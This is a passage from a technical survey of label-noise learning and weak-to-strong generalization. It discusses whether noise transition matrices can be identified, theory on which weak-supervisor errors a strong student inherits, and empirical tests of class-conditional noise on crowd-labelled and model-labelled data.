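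These assumptions seem too weak for that conclusion. With a single mode, any class-conditional supervisor that is right more than half the time on each class satisfies them, and the identity matrix fits its labels as well as the true matrix does. Recovering T⁽ᵏ⁾ inside a region would require a further assumption, such as an anchor point for every class in every region. Diagonal dominance also excludes the most important mode for the small model that misses sarcasm, because that model labels sarcastic complaints correctly only 28% of the time.

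### Confidence scores

*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives each weak label a score equal to the probability that the label is correct. True scores would separate the two worlds, because the "just great" reviews would score 1 in world A and 0 in world B. With two classes and a supervisor that sees only x, true scores would also give the student the clean posterior. For example, a review labelled "positive" with a score of 0.28 has a 28% chance of being positive.

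With more than two classes, the score does not show which other class is correct when the label is wrong. Berthon and colleagues therefore assume that x affects how often errors occur but not how those errors are divided among the other classes, so that Tᵢⱼ(x) = αᵢⱼ(1 − Tᵢᵢ(x)) with constant αᵢⱼ. A supervisor that mistakes blurry dogs for cats and distant dogs for sheep violates this assumption. The method also needs anchor points.

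For labels made by a neural network, they suggest using the probabilities it already outputs. They reason that labels given with probability 0.9 should be right nine times in ten on average. But an average can hide input-dependent errors. If the supervisor in the two-region example gave every label a confidence of 0.83, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 83% of its labels are right, even though only 35% are right on the hard inputs. The scores have to be accurate within the hard region, and checking this requires clean labels from that region.

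Noisy labels are a poor substitute for that check. Hanada and Futami (2026) explain in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that an excess of positive labels could mean either that the predicted probabilities are too low or that the annotator favours "positive".

### Why three independent labels are enough for a fixed matrix

Another remedy is to collect several labels for each input. Suppose three supervisors label the same inputs, each has a fixed error rate for each of the two classes, and their errors are independent given the true class. The unknowns are the share π of positive inputs and two error rates per supervisor, seven in total. The three labels can occur in eight combinations, whose frequencies sum to one, so seven of the frequencies are independent. Two supervisors would give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

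The equations can be solved explicitly. Let δⱼ be the probability that supervisor j labels a positive input positive, minus the probability that it labels a negative input positive. Write cⱼₖ for the covariance between the labels of supervisors j and k, coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and m for the average product of all three labels' deviations from their means. Independence gives

cⱼₖ = π(1 − π) δⱼδₖ and m = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) δ₁δ₂δ₃.

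The δs cancel in the ratio

m² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)),

which determines π up to swapping it with 1 − π. After that, c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = π(1 − π)δ₁² gives the size of δ₁, and the other two follow in the same way. The overall share of positive labels then fixes each supervisor's error rates. What remains is the choice between two mirror-image solutions with the class names exchanged, and assuming that the supervisors are right more often than wrong settles it.

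Liu and colleagues use a numerical example to show why the third label is needed. If 70% of inputs are positive and two supervisors each mislabel 20% of positives and 20% of negatives, both say "positive" on 46% of inputs and both say "negative" on 22%. The same frequencies arise, up to rounding, if 80% of inputs are positive and the supervisors each mislabel 24.2% of positives and 7% of negatives. A third supervisor of the same kind would distinguish the two cases, because all three would say "positive" on 36.1% of inputs in the first case and 34.8% in the second.

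For more than two classes, the argument uses a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. Three labels still suffice if the rows of each matrix are linearly independent, as Liu and colleagues require. Without this condition, *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) gives a minimum of 2C − 1 labels per input for C classes, which is three for two classes but 19 for ten.

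*Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) applies Kruskal's theorem to inputs that carry several tags, where noisy labels for two other tags can replace the missing ones. Hanada and Futami need only two annotators because they split the inputs into a group with high predicted scores and a group with low ones. If the groups contain different shares of positives, the six observed frequencies determine all six unknowns. This method assumes that each annotator has the same error rates in both groups, which is false if the annotator does worse on inputs with middling or low scores.

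### What changes when the matrix varies

Liu and colleagues prove that three labels are also necessary and sufficient at a single input x if more than one class is possible there. The labels must be independent and identically distributed given x and the true class, and they must be informative, meaning that the rows of T(x) for the possible classes are linearly independent. A model that takes only x as input fails this last condition because all those rows are equal. Querying a deterministic model three times returns the same label each time, and sampling three answers gives more information about p̃(x) but none about the true class.

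For a model, then, the theorem can apply only to groups of inputs, and difficulty may vary within a group. Suppose three supervisors all have the error rates of the two-region example, and their errors are independent within each region. All three are wrong on 5.5% of inputs, compared with 0.5% if their errors were independent across all inputs at the overall rate of 17%. Because frequent agreement lowers the error rate that the three-label calculation produces, the estimate is 9% instead of 17%.

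Treating the hard region separately restores independence, but the mirror-image solutions return, because a 65% error rate becomes a 35% error rate when the class names are exchanged. Liu and colleagues count either solution as a success and suggest choosing between them by limiting noise to below 50%. In the hard region, this limit selects the 35% solution, which assigns the wrong class to every input.

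Input-dependent noise is harder to identify when the groups of inputs that share a noise matrix are unknown. Liu and colleagues show that when the groups are known, a single weak label per input is enough if the inputs have at least K informative features that are independent given the true class, where K is the number of classes. When the groups are unknown, the requirement rises to 2GK − 1 features for G groups. With five groups, that is 19 features for two classes and 99 for ten.

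Neighbouring inputs could also supply extra labels. If an input and its two nearest neighbours have the same true class and the same matrix, their three labels can be used as three labels for one input. Liu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which over 99% of inputs met this condition with features from a network trained on clean labels, and around 80% with weaker features. But the labels must also be independent given the class, and a model tends to label similar inputs alike. All the "just great" reviews get the label "positive", so neighbours among them have matching labels in both worlds.

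*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) estimates a separate matrix for each cluster of nodes in a graph. It rejects the concentration of labels within a cluster as a measure of reliability, because mixed labels can come from either annotation errors or a real mixture of classes. Instead, it relies partly on agreement between neighbouring nodes, but this agreement would be just as high where the model makes the same mistake on all of them.

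De Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, require only that nearby inputs have similar transition matrices T(x). They argue that unlimited data should then determine T(x) uniquely. Smoothness alone can't guarantee this, because using the identity matrix for every input is as smooth as possible and fits any weak labels. Their method also extracts examples whose labels it treats as correct, and these examples must be what rules out the identity.

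### Supervisors that fail together

Using several models helps only if they fail on different inputs. A later section covers the evidence that models share errors. If three models mislabel the same reviews, they always agree, and the three-label calculation estimates their error rate as zero. *VoirDire* (2026) proves a related result for language models that score answers as judges. It assumes that the scores depend linearly on the quantity of interest and one nuisance factor, both normally distributed. Rotating the two factors leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so the judges' ordinary outputs do not reveal which direction corresponds to the quantity of interest, however many judges there are.

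Nguyen and colleagues have a positive result for several annotators whose errors depend on the input only occasionally. If three supervisors normally mislabel 10% of each class, all three have the same noisy posterior on an ordinary input, 0.1 + 0.8p(x), so every ordinary input falls on a line when the three values are plotted against one another. An input where one supervisor's noisy posterior is 0.9 and the others' are 0.2 lies off the line and can be identified as an exception. With more classes and unequal supervisors, ordinary inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace instead of on a line.

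Under the theorem, the method recovers both the exceptions and the clean classifier as the number of labels grows. The exceptions must be a minority and lie outside the subspace. The theorem also requires near-anchor points and, for each class, an annotator who is almost always right about it, or else a condition on how widely the clean posteriors are spread. The method doesn't estimate T(x) on the exceptions.

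Weak models that fail in the same way on the same inputs violate the subspace requirement. If all three supervisors give a group of obvious negatives a noisy posterior of 0.65, the group falls on the line at the same point as ordinary inputs that have a 69% chance of being positive.

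## Which supervisor errors a strong student copies, in theory

A student trained on weak labels does not have to copy every supervisor error, even though the labels alone do not show where the errors are. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) give the example of a supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that uses only word counts can reproduce this rule, including its mistakes, by putting all its weight on those two words. A student that uses text embeddings from a pretrained language model, which place reviews with similar meanings close together, cannot fit all the mistakes and may be more accurate than the rule.

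A student can improve on its labels only by disagreeing with some of them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for a loss equivalent to cross-entropy, the student's loss is lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Training on weak labels minimises this disagreement, so a student that fits the labels more closely has less room to improve on the supervisor.

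### Correction through correctly labelled neighbours

Lang and colleagues split the inputs of one true class into good inputs, which have the right weak label, and bad inputs, which have the wrong one. The share of bad inputs, α, must be below one half. Each input also has neighbours, such as its paraphrases. A student is robust at an input if it gives that input and all its neighbours the same label.

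If a robust student is right on an input that the supervisor labelled correctly, it is also right on that input's mislabelled neighbours. To copy the wrong labels, it would have to misclassify the correctly labelled input too, which would raise its training error. The increase is large when a mislabelled input has many correctly labelled neighbours.

Expansion measures how well connected the good inputs are to the bad ones. The data have expansion c if, for every set U of good inputs that meets two conditions, the share of all bad inputs that have a neighbour in U is more than c times the share of all good inputs that U contains. U must be sufficiently large, and it must be possible for U to be the set of good inputs on which some student is right and robust.

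For a student that is robust everywhere and fits the weak labels reasonably well, the theorem limits the error on the class to

d + α(1 − 3c/2),

where d is the fraction of inputs on which the student disagrees with the weak labels. With c = 0 this is d + α, which is true of any student and any labels. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, under a stricter form of expansion.

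The 10,000 negative reviews from the first section show how the pattern of errors affects this bound. Suppose the student can tell plain complaints from sarcastic ones but makes no finer distinction, and a review's neighbours are all the reviews of the same kind. One supervisor spreads its errors evenly over the negative reviews, and the other is the small model that misses sarcasm.

| | Scattered errors | Clustered errors |
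|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on 9,000 plain complaints | 810 | 180 |
| Wrong labels on 1,000 sarcastic complaints | 90 | 720 |
| Supervisor's error rate | 9% | 9% |
| Expansion c | just under 1 | 0.2 |
| Bound on the student's error rate | 4.5% | 10.9% |
| Student's actual error rate | 0% | 10% |

The low expansion in the clustered column comes from a student that is right only on plain complaints. Correctly labelled plain complaints make up 97% of the good inputs, but they neighbour only 180 of the 900 bad inputs (20%). The student that best fits these labels classifies every sarcastic complaint as positive, so it does slightly worse than its supervisor.

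A block of similar inputs that all have the wrong label is worse still. If the only neighbours of a mislabelled review are other mislabelled reviews, c is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any correction. The sarcastic "just great" reviews of the previous section could form such a block, but the small model made no other errors there, so it would correctly label a paraphrase without those two words. A student that treats paraphrases alike could then correct the error. If the small model failed on sarcasm in any wording, paraphrasing would not help, because the paraphrases would be sarcastic too.

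None of this removes the need for clean labels. Calling two reviews neighbours means assuming that they usually belong to the same class, and measuring expansion requires knowing which weak labels are wrong.

Lang and colleagues measured it on film reviews. Their supervisor was a rule that counts the words "incredible" and "horrible", and their student was a linear classifier on fixed sentence embeddings. A paraphrasing model and GPT-4 produced the neighbours.

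| True class | Expansion | Supervisor's error | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The bounds come from a sharper version of the theorem, and the student's errors are the worst of five training runs. As the bounds suggested, the student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews but made no net reduction in errors on positive ones. This is one small experiment, and the true expansion values could be lower because the search covered a limited number of trained students.

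### The part of an error that the student can represent

There is an exact formula for squared loss and students whose predictions are linear in their training labels. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) write the supervisor's output as g = f + e, where f is the target function and e is the error. The student can represent a fixed set of functions, such as all weighted sums of a frozen network's features. With unlimited data, it learns the function in this set closest to g.

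This splits e into a part e∥ that the student can represent and a part e⊥ at right angles to everything it can represent. The mean squared errors are

supervisor: ‖e∥‖² + ‖e⊥‖²

student: A + ‖e∥‖²,

where A is the error the student would have with clean labels. The student inherits e∥ in full and filters out e⊥, so it beats the supervisor exactly when ‖e⊥‖² is greater than A.

The formula helps explain when class-level correction works. The supervisor from the second section mislabels 5% of easy inputs and 65% of hard ones. If the classes are coded as +1 and −1 and y is the true label, a student that can recognise the class but not the difficulty can represent only multiples of y. The multiple closest to the weak labels is 0.66y, because 83% of those labels are right and 17% are wrong. Its sign is correct on every input, and correction with the average matrix amounts to dividing by 0.66,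 which recovers y exactly.

A student that also detects difficulty learns 0.9y on easy inputs and −0.3y on hard ones. It inherits a squared error of about 0.35, compared with 0.12 for the student that cannot detect difficulty, and correction leaves it wrong on every hard input, as the second section showed. So the same matrix, applied to the same weak labels, works only for the student that cannot detect difficulty. However, a student that can identify the class of every hard input without detecting anything unusual about it is an idealisation, and a capable model may well detect the difference.

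### Equal average error, different students

Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the supervisors are equally accurate but the students differ in accuracy. Each world has two supervisors, with squared errors of 8 and 2. The student can represent one direction of error but not another, and its error with clean labels is 2.

| | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Larger error filtered, smaller inherited | 8 and 2 (average 5) | 2 and 4 (average 3) |
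| Larger error inherited, smaller filtered | 8 and 2 (average 5) | 10 and 2 (average 6) |

When the student filters out the larger error, the less accurate supervisor trains the better student, so choosing supervisors by accuracy would pick the wrong one. Knowing how the supervisors' errors correlate would not help either. Li and Cai prove that, if the errors can point in enough directions, the same correlations are compatible with any student error between A and A plus the supervisor's error.

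Unlabelled inputs cannot settle which case holds. Let s be the student's output and ⟨f, g − s⟩ the average product of f and g − s over the inputs. The reduction in squared error from supervisor to student is

‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, g − s⟩.

Everything here is observable except the target f. Suppose that u, z and v are independent features that equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the student can represent u and z but not v. The supervisor outputs 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. If f is u/2 + v, the supervisor's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training increased the error. If f is −(u/2 + v), the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so training reduced it. As with the "just great" reviews, everything observable is the same in both cases, including the disagreement between student and supervisor. In at least one of them, a procedure without clean labels therefore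 has at least a 50% chance of misjudging whether training helps.

A few clean labels help a lot because the missing quantity is a single average. A random sample of n clean labels estimates it with an error of order 1/√n, regardless of how many features the student has. Choosing how to weight m supervisors adds an excess error of order (m − 1)/n at worst. But Li and Cai warn that random samples can miss rare kinds of input. If the supervisor fails on a group that makes up 1% of the data, 100 random clean labels have a 37% chance of including no member of that group.

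*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a related split in high-dimensional linear regression. The student can filter out much of the supervisor's variance, but what the supervisor structurally cannot represent caps the student's performance.

### Learning a hard feature from easy examples

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its own features. Each input has three patches: two contain signals about the class and one contains random noise. Signals can be easy or hard. A hard signal can appear as a vector ν or as −ν with the same label, so a linear model gains nothing from it. The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, so it guesses at random on inputs that have only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network with a nonlinearity, which can use separate filters for ν and −ν.

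The student can learn the hard signal from inputs that contain both the easy and the hard signal. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, so the student can associate the hard signal with the right class. In the review example, these would be reviews that contain both a sarcastic remark and a plain complaint. The small model labels them correctly because of the complaint, and the student could learn from them what sarcasm looks like.

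When data are scarce, the student fits all its labels, partly by memorising the noise in individual inputs. Oh and colleagues prove that its test error still becomes very small above a certain sample size, but that below a similar threshold it stays at a fixed fraction of the share of hard-only inputs. When data are abundant, a student that stops training early predicts the true class of every training input, including the mislabelled ones. In their simulations, further training removed this advantage, but they do not prove that result.

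Another test of the idea used pairs of handwritten digits, some bright and some very dim. With 500 training pairs, the student scored 84.6%, against 86.1% for its supervisor. With 1,500 it scored 88.5% against 86.4%, and with 2,500 its lead shrank to 0.7 points. The rise and fall in its lead match the theory, but the student's accuracy varied by one to four points between runs.

The proof assumes that inputs with both signals far outnumber hard-only inputs and that the linear supervisor is wrong on exactly half of the hard-only ones. Both assumptions favour the student. In the simulations, 30% of inputs had both signals, with one hard signal each, and 30% were hard-only, with two hard signals each. Hard signals therefore appeared with correct labels twice as often as with wrong ones. If the supervisor had mislabelled every hard-only input, the ratio would have been reversed, and the student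 would have started by learning the wrong association. A supervisor that always mistakes sarcasm for praise is closer to that case than to random guessing.

### Errors that more data does not remove

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether a student eventually reaches the target, which is a stricter test than beating its supervisor. They assume a language model produces answers from a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different personas. The ideal fine-tuned model would use the same concepts as the base model in different proportions. The weak supervisor's answers reflect the new proportions but are biased within each concept.

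Under these assumptions, weak training converges to the wrong function in the regression settings analysed. Weak training fits the student to the weak labels, and possibly to some of the base model's own data. Both sources are biased, and collecting more data from either does not remove the bias.

Label refinement avoids part of the problem. The strong model sees the weak labels in a prompt and writes new answers, which replace the weak labels in training. These answers come from the strong model's own concepts, so the weak supervisor's bias does not pass straight into them. But the model has to infer the intended concept from biased examples. If it picks the right concept 90% of the time, 10% of the refined labels come from a wrong one, and relabeling more inputs does not lower that share.

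Somerstep and colleagues do find a procedure that converges to the target. It estimates the concepts in the strong and the weak data separately, matches them, and combines the strong model's concepts with the new proportions. It works only if the data determine the mixture and each weak concept is closer to its own counterpart than to any other. They do not expect it to be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small test, they tried to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona using answers from weaker models. Training on the weak answers lowered its accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. A version of their procedure based on clustering did well on both accuracy and persona.

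These results are compatible with the gains that Lang and colleagues describe, because a student can outperform its supervisor and still never reach the target.

### From simple students to fine-tuned language models

Most of these theories fix in advance what the student can represent. Li and Cai's formula requires a linear learner whose settings do not depend on the weak labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) relate the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor under weaker conditions and for more kinds of loss, but this relation does not identify which errors the student will keep. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that the student's error can be as small as the square of the supervisor's in two-layer networks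 with random features. Oh and colleagues train the features, but in a small network that starts from random weights and on data built from a few signals.

Fine-tuning a large pretrained model on weak labels changes the features themselves, so which errors the student copies and which it filters out can change during training. A network large enough to memorise its training set can represent every error in it, so which errors it copies depends on what it learns first and when training stops. Pretraining affects both. No theory described here predicts which of the supervisor's errors the student will copy for a given pair of language models.

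They also do not show how often accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value to the student in practice. In an artificial set of supervisors, Li and Cai found a rank correlation between accuracy and that value of 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when errors had structure. All their experiments use synthetic data, and they leave open whether real supervisors behave this way.

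## Statistical tests on labels made by people

The best early data on how real supervisors distribute their errors come from human annotators. Researchers have paid them to label images whose correct labels were already known, which makes it possible to test the class-conditional assumption.

### Comparing groups within a class

If errors are random within a class, any two groups of inputs from that class should have the same confusion rates, provided the groups are chosen without looking at the weak labels. So the test is to split one true class by some feature and check whether the groups' confusion rates differ by more than chance would produce.

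Suppose someone checks 400 negative reviews by hand and finds that the small model mislabelled 7 of the 360 plain complaints and 29 of the 40 sarcastic ones. Its overall error rate is 9%, so if the error rate depended only on the class, we would expect 3.6 errors among the sarcastic reviews. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. It would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty if the assumption held, and here it is about 219.

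The test result depends on how the inputs are grouped. If the same person had compared long reviews with short ones, and sarcasm had been equally common in both, each group would have an error rate near 9% and the test would detect no difference. Failing to reject the assumption therefore supports the assumption only for the features that define the groups. With large samples, the test can reject the assumption because of differences too small to matter. With 1,000 inputs per group and error rates around 18%, a gap of 3.4 percentage points is enough for a rejection, but a gap that small changes no decision when the two classes are clearly separated.

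Some human errors fit the assumption. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), which covers human-coded texts, explains that errors fit only if they come from pure mistakes or inattention, not from anything in the text.

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and Yang, 2021) presents a test of whether error rates differ between classes or are uniform. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2023) extends the test to more flexible classifiers. A rejection in either test favours class-conditional noise over uniform noise but leaves open whether errors vary within a class.

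### Crowd workers and small photographs

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created the CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N labels for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and one worker labelled each CIFAR-100 image.

| Label set | Source of each label | Wrong labels |
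|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, random 1, 2 and 3 | One worker | 17.2%, 18.1%, 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | A wrong label if any of the three workers gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N, coarse | One worker, 20 broad classes | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100N, fine | One worker, 100 classes | 40.2% |

These workers were individually wrong about 18% of the time. The worst set has a 40% error rate because it collects their mistakes.

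Wei and colleagues split each true class into five clusters, using image features from a network trained on the clean labels, and recorded how often each cluster received each label. For comparison, they generated artificial labels with the same average transition matrix but with errors that were random within each class. They measured the distance between each cluster's human and artificial label frequencies, and the distance between two sets of artificial frequencies when the clustering changed slightly. If the human errors were also random within each class, the two kinds of distance should be about equal.

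A t-test on the CIFAR-10N distances rejected the hypothesis that label errors depend only on the class (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). When each class was tested separately, the p-value was below 0.05 for nine of the ten classes, all except automobile.

That p-value is probably too small. The researchers repeated the measurement ten times with randomly altered images, but the human labels were the same each time, so the repetitions are not independent evidence. The rejection is still believable. The clusters are also relevant to training, because a student that learns similar features could tell them apart.

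On CIFAR-100N, the overall test gave p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but only about 50 of the 100 classes had p-values below 0.05. Wei and colleagues conclude that human noise may be class-conditional for some classes. Small samples could also explain the higher p-values in the other classes. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 images, so the average cluster has 100. An error rate of 40% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about five percentage points. The clusters in CIFAR-10N are ten times as large.

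Some of the variation in CIFAR-100N comes from the clean labels. Several photographs show a man holding a flatfish. The clean label is "flatfish", but many workers chose "man", which the dataset counts as an error. Such errors depend on the picture, but they are weak evidence of how well the workers see.

Error rates also vary for reasons unrelated to the image. Wei and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images at random into ten batches, and the error rate of individual labels ranged from about 13% in one batch to between 23% and 28% in another. They suspect that careless or malicious workers labeled more of the worse batch. Because the batches were random, a student can't infer the batch from the image. This source of error is therefore harmless to the class-level model, and clustering by image features would correctly not detect it.

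The p-value does not measure how much accuracy is lost when the assumption is violated. Wei and colleagues trained the same network with forward correction on the human labels and on artificial class-conditional labels drawn from the same matrix. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the network reached 79.8% accuracy with the human labels and 86.9% with the artificial ones. On CIFAR-100N, it reached 57.0% and 56.9%. The tests reject the assumption on both datasets, but only CIFAR-10N shows a loss in accuracy.

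These error patterns also can't be assumed to hold for models. All three workers chose the same label for 60.3% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and the correct label for 59.8%, so they agreed on a wrong label for about 240 images. A majority vote among the workers halved the error rate, but a vote over repeated labels from a deterministic model would not reduce its errors, because the model gives the same label each time.

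### Predicting the errors on Clothing1M

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, devised a test that needs no groups. If errors are random within each class, nothing in a picture helps to predict them. The best way to guess a noisy label is then to identify the true class and name the label which that class receives most often. Apart from sampling error, no network can predict the noisy labels of new images with an error rate below

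1 − Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ Tᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the share of images in class i. A network that beats this floor has learned to predict some of the errors.

They applied the test to Clothing1M, the dataset of clothing images on which Patrini and colleagues had found only a small gain from forward correction. *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset in work on training networks with millions of noisy labels and a limited number of clean ones. The images are from shopping websites and the noisy labels come from the surrounding text, so the errors come more from a labelling rule than from annotators who looked at the pictures.

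Chen and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on 500,000 of the images and tested it on the rest. Using the published confusion matrix for T, and class shares from about 14,000 images with clean labels, they calculated a floor of 38.17% for the error rate on the noisy labels. The network's error rate was 16.05%. A standard inequality limits the probability that the error rate on m test images falls at least ε below the floor to exp(−2mε²). For a gap of 0.2212 and half a million images, this limit is about 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰.

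Most of that exponent comes from the size of the test set. With 5,000 images, the same gap would give about 10⁻²¹². The calculation also treats T and the class shares as exact, although both are estimates. Errors in these estimates could explain the result on their own only if the most common label covered 84% of the images in an average class instead of 62%. Sampling error is unlikely to produce a difference that large, but it could arise if the images with clean labels were unrepresentative of the rest.

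The proof also requires test images that are independent of the training images, but a shopping website may show several photographs of one product beside the same text. A random split would put some of these photographs in each half, and the network could then recognise the product and repeat its label.

If the estimates hold and duplicates are few, the size of the gap is more informative than the probability. The network matched the noisy labels 22 percentage points more often than is possible by always guessing each class's most common label. It can gain this advantage only on images where a particular wrong label is more likely than the right one, so at least 22% of the images must be like this. Errors on such images are the ones that do lasting harm when classes are clearly separated. This is consistent with the 69% accuracy on clean labels that Patrini and colleagues reported for training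 without correction.

For the same reason, the test misses milder violations. If the supervisor in the two-region example mislabelled 45% of the hard inputs instead of 65%, the best guess at its label would be the true class for every input. The lowest achievable error would then equal the 13% floor, so the test would not detect the violation.

### Giving each item a difficulty

Crowdsourcing researchers encountered the same problem in data with several labels per item. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) points out that Dawid and Skene's model implicitly assumes a worker does equally well on every item in a class.

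Repeated labels can reveal a violation of the class-level assumption without any image features. In the two-region example, ten independent labels would contain an average of 0.5 errors for an easy input and 6.5 for a hard one. If errors occurred randomly at the overall rate, the average would be 1.7 for both. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) makes a similar comparison with artificial noise. Over ten rounds, noise generated with a language model repeatedly affected the same items, while class-level noise spread evenly over each class.

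The best-known model with item difficulty dates from 2009. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, call it GLAD, and in it the probability that annotator i labels item j correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢβⱼ)).

Here αᵢ is the annotator's ability, which can be negative, and βⱼ is a positive number that is smaller for harder items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with β = 1.5 and 55% of the time on one with β = 0.1. The fitting works as in Dawid and Skene's method, but estimates abilities and difficulties instead of the matrices. The annotators may be automatic classifiers as well as people.

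In a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD inferred the wrong label for 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but a majority vote would almost never be wrong at that ratio, and the reported errors fit a ratio of 1 to 25.

Whitehill and colleagues also asked 20 online workers to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles in 160 photographs. GLAD agreed with expert labels on 78% of the photographs, and a majority vote agreed on 72%. Since they did not run Dawid and Skene's method on these photographs, the gain could come entirely from weighting annotators by ability rather than from modeling difficulty.

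GLAD leaves out the errors that matter most for a weak supervisor. In GLAD, an annotator with positive ability (α) is right at least half the time, however hard the item is. With two classes, such an annotator's errors are the harmless kind that Menon and colleagues describe. The small model is right on only 28% of sarcastic complaints but on most other reviews, and no single value of α allows both.

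It also has no confusion matrix. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the model's version for more than two classes treats all wrong labels as equally likely, which is seldom realistic. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) adds item terms to each worker's confusion matrix. Without those terms, its model reduces to Dawid and Skene's.

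Older models from educational testing subtract difficulty from ability instead of multiplying the two, so accuracy can fall below one half on a hard enough item. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) argues for studying these models too, because difficulty in GLAD only flattens the curve relating ability to accuracy. But when the true labels are unknown, allowing accuracy below one half brings back the mirror-image solutions. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) avoids them by excluding solutions in which raters do worse than chance. Its models fit real ratings better than Dawid and Skene's, which failed to reproduce the observed rating patterns.

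GLAD also assumes that annotators err independently once ability, difficulty and the true label are fixed, so if the annotators are models that make the same mistakes, a hard item would look easy. GLAD treats difficulty as a separate number for each item, with no link to the item's features. Estimating that number therefore requires several labels for the item, and a single weak supervisor provides only one.

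## Evidence that models err on difficult and atypical inputs

The claim that models err on difficult inputs can easily become circular. If "difficult" means that models get an input wrong, the claim is true by definition, however the errors fall within a class. A real test needs a measure of difficulty that does not use the errors of the model under test. Four such measures appear in the studies below:

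- Human success rates. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates each puzzle by how players fare on it.
- Assigned difficulty levels. They also use OMNI-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that come with such levels.
- The record of other models. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, record how early in training other networks learn each example.
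- Distance from typical examples. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, check how many layers a network needs before an input lands among training examples of the class it finally predicts.

None of them measures how rare an input is in the training data, so the evidence is weaker for rare inputs than for difficult ones.

### The order in which networks learn

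Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, starting each copy from different random weights. At most stages of training, either nearly all copies classified a given image correctly or nearly all got it wrong. If errors were random within a class and each copy were right 60% of the time, all 27 would be right on only about one image in a million.

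To compare network designs, they scored each image by the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over the course of training. An image that the copies learn early gets a high score. The scores from ResNet-50 correlate strongly with those from other designs:

| Network compared with ResNet-50 | Its final error rate | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies of ResNet-50 | 24% | 0.99 |
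| DenseNet | 27% | 0.97 |
| AlexNet | 45% | 0.87 |

Part of this correlation must come from classes that are easy or hard for every network, and a transition matrix can represent those class differences. But they can't explain why nearly all the copies were right, or nearly all were wrong, about a given image, unless accuracy on almost every class was close to 0 or 100%.

ResNet-50 learned the images that AlexNet could classify before it learned others. AlexNet, the weak supervisor in *Co-Supervised Learning*, would therefore mislabel mainly the images that a stronger network learns late.

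The shared order disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, and on artificial datasets they built. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned the CIFAR-10 images in an order that correlated only weakly with the networks' order (0.35, or 0.05 when it used features from a pretrained network). Difficulty therefore depends on the learner as well as the image. The 27 copies also agreed less on images that were less like their training data, such as computer-generated pictures and random noise, though still more than chance would produce. So models may fail in less similar ways on atypical inputs than on difficult but ordinary ones.

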